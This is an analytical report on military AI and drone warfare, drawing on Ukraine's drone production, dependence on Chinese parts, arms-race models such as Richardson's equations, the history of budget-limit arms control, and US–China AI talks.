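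This strongly supports the idea that a small budget can buy a large military effect, but with several qualifications. The casualty figures are Ukrainian, and no outsider can verify them. Units earn points for recorded hits and exchange those points for equipment, so they have a reason to credit drones. The $1.6 billion excludes the cost of pilots, larger drones and the equipment that finds targets. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) also says that FPV drones spread in response to a shortage of artillery shells, so some of these soldiers might otherwise have died from shellfire.

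Most of the effect comes from piloted drones rather than AI. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that a new first-person-view (FPV) pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

AI guidance is spreading, however, and it is cheap. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If it raises the share of $350 drones that reach their targets from 15 to 75 per cent, the cost of each drone that gets through, including the module, falls from about $2,300 to about $870. A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still imprecise.

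### How quickly the enemy responds

The main defence against drones is jamming, which cuts the radio link to the pilot. Both sides responded by connecting some drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect. AI guidance over the last stretch of the flight is another way to counter jamming. To protect themselves from drones, armies have also turned to decoys, smoke and covers that hide heat.

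Ukraine has adapted its institutions to this pace. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022, but can now take as little as two weeks. In the first eight months of 2026 the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, or about six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). A soldier told Steckler that if a drone fails, the unit stops using it.

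Adoption can be fast when a country is fighting for survival and the weapons are cheap. But the same speed makes any advantage shorter. A state that stockpiled a million drones in peacetime could find that its enemy had learned to jam them, so factories and quick updates are more valuable than a large stock. Approving an autonomous fighter jet in two weeks would also be dangerous, because a failure would cost far more than the few hundred dollars lost with a cheap drone.

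### Dependence on Chinese parts

Chinese components made up about 38 per cent of Ukrainian-made drones in 2025, according to The Public. That figure understates the dependence, because a drone cannot fly without a motor even if the rest of it is made in Ukraine. Manufacturers cited by Militarnyi said Ukraine makes 85 per cent of its drone frames and housings but no more than 25 per cent of its motors and thermal cameras.

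China can use this dependence. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, says Chinese export restrictions tripled some prices overnight and halted production lines. According to the Kyiv Independent, Trent Emeneker, who leads a Pentagon team that approves drones, said China could shut down the global industry for a year. Russia also relies heavily on Chinese parts, so Beijing could in principle influence how many drones both sides can build.

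### American and Chinese production

Euromaidan Press, citing Bloomberg, puts US output at about 100,000 combat drones a year. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day, so a year of American production would last it about 11 days. The US Army's SkyFoundry programme aims for millions of drones within two or three years, but American law keeps Chinese components out of weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this made drones "literally 100 times more expensive" to build in the United States. That may be an exaggeration, but the Pentagon has begun to buy from Ukraine. UA.News reports an additional order for 1,320 drones, which is about what Ukraine uses in three and a half hours.

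China's advantage is its civilian industry, which supplies over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and 90 per cent of those sold in the United States. Its military output is harder to establish. TechRadar (2026) puts the combined output of China and Russia below 20 million drones a year, but that limit is too loose to show how many drones China's armed forces receive.

American and allied firms still dominate advanced AI chips, so the two countries have opposite strengths. If the United States has software quality of 10 and one unit of airframes, while China has 5 of each, the bottleneck model gives a capability of 1.8 for the United States and 5 for China. These invented numbers illustrate why a lead in AI models might not bring a lead in drone warfare.

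Ukraine's experience may not carry over to a war in the Pacific. Drones dominate a zone about 20 kilometres deep along the Ukrainian front, whereas the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide. Forces there would need larger, longer-range drones, which cost more and take longer to build.

### Whether slow adoption helps a faster rival

Barriers that slow a large military may help a small one. In Davidson's calculation, the danger arises because armed forces take years to buy what a challenger can use at once. Ukraine did something similar at sea. Scharre told Rodriguez that it had largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet, sinking and damaging warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions.

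A new force would avoid some of Steckler's barriers, because it would have no old doctrine to defend and no Congress to persuade, and it might ignore the laws of war. But it would still have to make the technology work, test it and find parts. Ukraine took three years to reach millions of drones, even with open government support and billions of dollars from its partners. A company or faction trying to do this in secret would have to import motors and batteries on a scale that suppliers and intelligence agencies would probably notice. The argument that a new force could move faster is stronger for cyberattacks, which require computers but no drone factory.

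### Whether AI could relieve the bottlenecks

AI is already easing one bottleneck, the time it takes to train skilled drone pilots. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian pilots hit their targets about 15 to 20 per cent of the time and elite pilots up to 75 per cent. With AI guidance over the final stretch, the rate exceeds 80 per cent after about 30 minutes of training. Software can thus replace months of practice, although someone still has to choose the target and get the drone close to it.

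Advanced AI might do more. Horowitz imagines it as 10,000 tireless Einsteins, who might invent better batteries, materials that reflect less radar energy, or new ways to find submarines. If AI also increased the number of airframes tenfold, capability in the bottleneck model would rise to 10 instead of 2.1. The industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would have this kind of effect. Horowitz cautions that nobody can know which breakthroughs will come or when, and Scharre complains that some forecasts treat superintelligence as a reason to ignore physical limits.

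For now, the AI boom is making some shortages worse. RBC-Ukraine reports that data centres have helped push up the price of the fibre-optic cable that drone makers need. Builders of uncrewed ships also compete with data centres for engines, which the centres use in their generators. An early sign that AI is starting to ease the production bottleneck might be motors or batteries, designed with its help, that factories can make without Chinese materials.

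## Whether defence budgets would reveal an AI arms race

With cheap drones and commercially funded AI, a state could gain a lot of military capability without much change in its defence budget. Yet scholars have usually looked for arms races in defence budgets.

### How scholars identify an arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI a test for arms races that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, two or more states must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between them rather than domestic pressures. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 per cent, reaching as much as 20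 to 25 per cent.

Other scholars use other thresholds for an arms race, and the choice affects their results. Wallace found that war followed 23 of 28 disputes between states in an arms race, but only three of 71 other disputes. Paul Diehl, using a different measure, found that war followed three of 13 disputes with an arms race and nine of 73 without, too small a difference to rule out chance. In 1997 Susan Sample applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes and found that war followed 14 of 53 with an arms race and 17 of 204 without. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers should rely less on spending data. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement errors in the spending data threaten findings based on them.

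NATO's European members have raised military spending by about 15 per cent a year since 2022, which looks like one side of an arms race by Wallace's threshold. The rivalry between the United States and China does not look like an arms race by that measure, because real military spending grew by about 5.5 per cent a year in China and 1.2 per cent in the United States between 2016 and 2025.

But a defence budget can grow slowly while one part of it grows rapidly. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of the budget, and spending on it doubles every year for three years while all other spending stays constant. Spending on AI grows eightfold, but the whole budget grows by only 7 per cent, or 2.3 per cent a year, which is less than Wallace considered normal.

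### Why some analysts reject the label

Scharre's main objection is that military AI spending is too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 per cent of the total. The share was still about 1 per cent in the 2027 request, excluding one-time infrastructure. Private investment is far larger, but Scharre points out that most of it does not go into weapons.

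James Lewis makes a broader objection in *AI and Arms Races*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank. In earlier races, governments could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead. AI is a software tool that dozens of private firms develop for profit, and there are enough statistics about it for an analyst to support any conclusion by choosing among them.

Others doubt that both the US and China are racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the idea of a US–China race for dominance comes almost entirely from the West. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. But public behaviour is weak evidence of military plans, and China has been buying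 AI for its armed forces for years.

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Such a competition could do harm without much spending. Each side might automate more decisions to keep up with the other's speed, until people could no longer control the fighting. Each might also skip safety tests. Schedule pressure led the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Skipping tests saves money in the short run, so this kind of competition could even lower a defence budget.

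### Richardson's equations

The standard mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' arms, often measured by spending, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those arms change. The coefficients k and l describe how strongly each state reacts to its rival's arms. The coefficients a and b describe "fatigue", the pressure to cut back as a state's own arms become a burden. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which lead a state to arm regardless of how heavily its rival is armed.

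Suppose a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 50. Spending settles at 100 each, because 0.5 × 100 − 100 + 50 = 0. If k and l rise to 0.9, it settles at 500. If they rise to 1.1, it never settles and both budgets keep growing. The general condition for a stable balance is:

ab > kl

In words, fatigue must outweigh the two states' reactions to each other.

Even then, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) show in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, slow reactions can upset the balance. They assume that each state responds to both sides' arms only after a delay, while it gathers intelligence, debates and builds factories. In the example, if time is in years, the balance holds only if the delay is shorter than about 1.05 years. They found that an earlier study had made this limit three times too long. With a longer delay, spending swings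 more and more widely around 100, and an analyst who saw only one upswing might mistake it for the start of unlimited growth.

The model is a poor guide to actual budgets. Richardson said its equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He took the exponential growth in the spending of Europe's two alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for the model, but Smith notes that such growth could also come from domestic politics or from a common response to a third country. Later studies have found little evidence that rivals react to each other's spending in a stable way. India and Pakistan were a partial exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

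### Matching capability instead of spending

Smith also points out that some states need to spend more than others to get the same capability. The following extension of the model is only an illustration, but it shows why this matters for AI.

Let each state try to match its rival's capability instead of its spending. If p and q are the capability per dollar of states A and B, then B's spending buys capability qy, which would cost A (q/p)y to match. The equations become:

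dx/dt = k(q/p)y − ax + g

dy/dt = l(p/q)x − by + h

If AI doubles capability per dollar for both states, q/p does not change, and each still spends 100 but gets twice the capability. If only A's capability per dollar rises, A needs less money to match B, and B needs more to match A. The table uses the same coefficients as before.

| A's capability per dollar, relative to B's | A's spending | B's spending | Total | A's capability, relative to B's |
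|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times | 89 | 117 | 206 | 1.14 |
| 2 times | 83 | 133 | 217 | 1.25 |
| 4 times | 75 | 200 | 275 | 1.50 |

The condition for a stable balance is still ab > kl, because q/p and p/q cancel when multiplied. With a 1.5-fold lead, total spending rises by only 3 per cent while A gains a 14 per cent advantage in capability. Someone watching the budgets would see B's spending rise and A's fall, and might take B for the aggressor.

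These results assume that B notices A's lead. Scharre told Rodriguez that governments can count aircraft and ships, but that it is very hard to know, without fighting, whose software for controlling a swarm of drones is better. Suppose A's capability per dollar doubles without B realising it. A then spends 71 and B 86, so total spending falls by 21 per cent, yet A has 1.67 times B's capability.

The illustration also assumes that grievances lead each state to spend a fixed amount of money. If grievances instead lead each state to seek a fixed amount of capability, doubling capability per dollar in both states would cut both budgets to 50. Under either assumption, military capability can grow rapidly while spending stays flat or falls.

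Budgets would reveal more if machines are the main limit on military AI, because a state cannot build millions of drones or thousands of interceptors without paying for them. The Pentagon's $75 billion request for drones and counter-drone systems, for example, was easy to see. A government could keep its total spending constant by retiring older weapons, which could hide the build-up in figures for spending as a share of GDP but not in the procurement budget.

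### Why attempts to limit military budgets failed

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 per cent and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly endorsed the idea, but the cuts never happened. China opposed them, and Western governments wanted a reliable way to measure and compare budgets first.

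UN experts spent much of the decade working on that problem. In 1980 the General Assembly adopted a standard form for states to report their military spending, but reporting was voluntary and the Soviet Union did not take part until the Cold War was ending.

Western doubts about Soviet figures proved justified. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev put that year's defence budget at 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the 20.2 billion previously published. A cut equal to 10 per cent of the published budget would have been less than 3 per cent of the real one.

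Outside estimates were not reliable enough to check compliance either. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet defence share, from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had concluded that Soviet weapons cost more to produce than it had thought, not because it had discovered a much larger army.

Arms control worked better when governments limited things they could count. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the tonnage of battleships, and the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could see.

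A budget limit would suit AI even less than it suited the weapons of the 1970s. A government could leave development to civilian companies, whose spending the limit would not cover. The limit could also favour whichever state had better technology. In the illustration, when A has twice B's capability per dollar, B spends 133 and holds A's advantage to 1.25. If a treaty capped each budget at 100, B could no longer make up for worse technology by spending more. A would spend 75, and its advantage would grow to 1.5.

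Limits on AI itself face a different problem, which is that inspections could reveal too much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other forces, but to check what an AI system is for, they might need its algorithms, training data and plans for use. That could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

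Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example through distinct hardware or safety protocols. Companies might join to keep access to government customers. Such markers could help governments identify a member's declared weapons, but a state with a secret programme would have a strong incentive to leave the markers out.

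### Signs other than spending

The variables x and y in Richardson's model don't have to be budgets, so analysts could apply the same reasoning to other signs of an arms race. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Sign | How visible it is | How easily civilian activity hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | High for large data centres, low for the work they do | Very easily |
| Drone output | Moderate | Easily for small drones, less so for long-range attack drones |
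| Procurement speed | Moderate in open societies, low in secretive ones | With difficulty |
| Exercises | High for ships and aircraft, low for their software | With difficulty |
| Deployments | High | With difficulty |

A large data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city, but its chips can switch quickly between commercial and military work. Computing capacity therefore indicates what a state could do more than what it intends. Drone factories are smaller and easier to disguise, although unusual imports of motors and batteries might give them away. Long-range attack drones reveal more about intent because they have few civilian uses.

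Procurement speed comes closer to measuring adoption. If an army cuts the time it takes to approve new software from five years to two months, its capability may soon rise even if its budget does not. Observers can see such changes in contract notices and revised procurement rules in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in China, where researchers have already studied thousands of notices.

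Exercises show whether troops can use the equipment bought for them. Hundreds of drones changing course together after losing contact with their operators would be strong evidence of autonomy, though a rehearsed display could look similar from a distance. Deployments are hard to hide but may come too late to give useful warning. American intelligence and satellite imagery revealed Russian troops gathering at Ukraine's border before the 2022 invasion, but a cyber force can prepare without moving anyone.

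Analysts can also misread the signs of an arms race or look for the wrong ones. In the late 1950s, leading American experts pressed for a rapid build-up because they believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States began to race. The Soviet Union was not ahead. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that it had four such missiles, all at one site, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

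In the 1980s the Soviet Union risked overestimating the American threat in a similar way. It built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. Scharre told Rodriguez that the KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents filled the system with worthless data. A government that rewards its analysts for finding evidence of an AI race could overestimate the threat too.

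### Whether smaller wars speed up the competition

Wars reveal military AI that doesn't show up in budgets and exercises, and they may also spread it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether wars other than those between great powers make a great-power war more likely. It includes the war in Ukraine because only one side is a great power.

They consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry commercial Nvidia processors that help them recognise targets, and Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Lessons from these wars spread through suppliers and partners. China provides an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian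 drone factory. Armed forces elsewhere have moved money into autonomous systems after seeing the results.

Kempkey and colleagues are much less certain that this makes a great-power war more likely. It could if governments believed that AI favours whoever attacks first, or if faster weapons left leaders less time to think during a crisis. But the war in Ukraine may suggest the opposite, because cheap drones and constant surveillance inflict heavy losses on large armoured attacks. Some of the new spending might also have happened without the war. They conclude that the competition will probably intensify, and that the added risk of a great-power war is plausible but possibly modest.

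The probabilities are the researchers' judgements rather than statistical estimates, and the researchers are more confident about the direction of an effect than its size. The evidence for the first step is still strong, and it suggests that foreign battlefields can give earlier warning than defence budgets, because armies usually see a weapon work before they ask for money to copy it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

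The two governments have begun to discuss AI but have announced no limits on military spending, computing capacity or drones. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such commitment in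 the written statements released after the talks.

A promise to keep weapons under human control would be hard to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chooses its target. A direct channel between governments for discussing incidents is more practical. If an autonomous vessel rammed another country's warship by mistake, the government operating the vessel could quickly say that it had not ordered an attack, although the other government would still have to decide whether to believe it.
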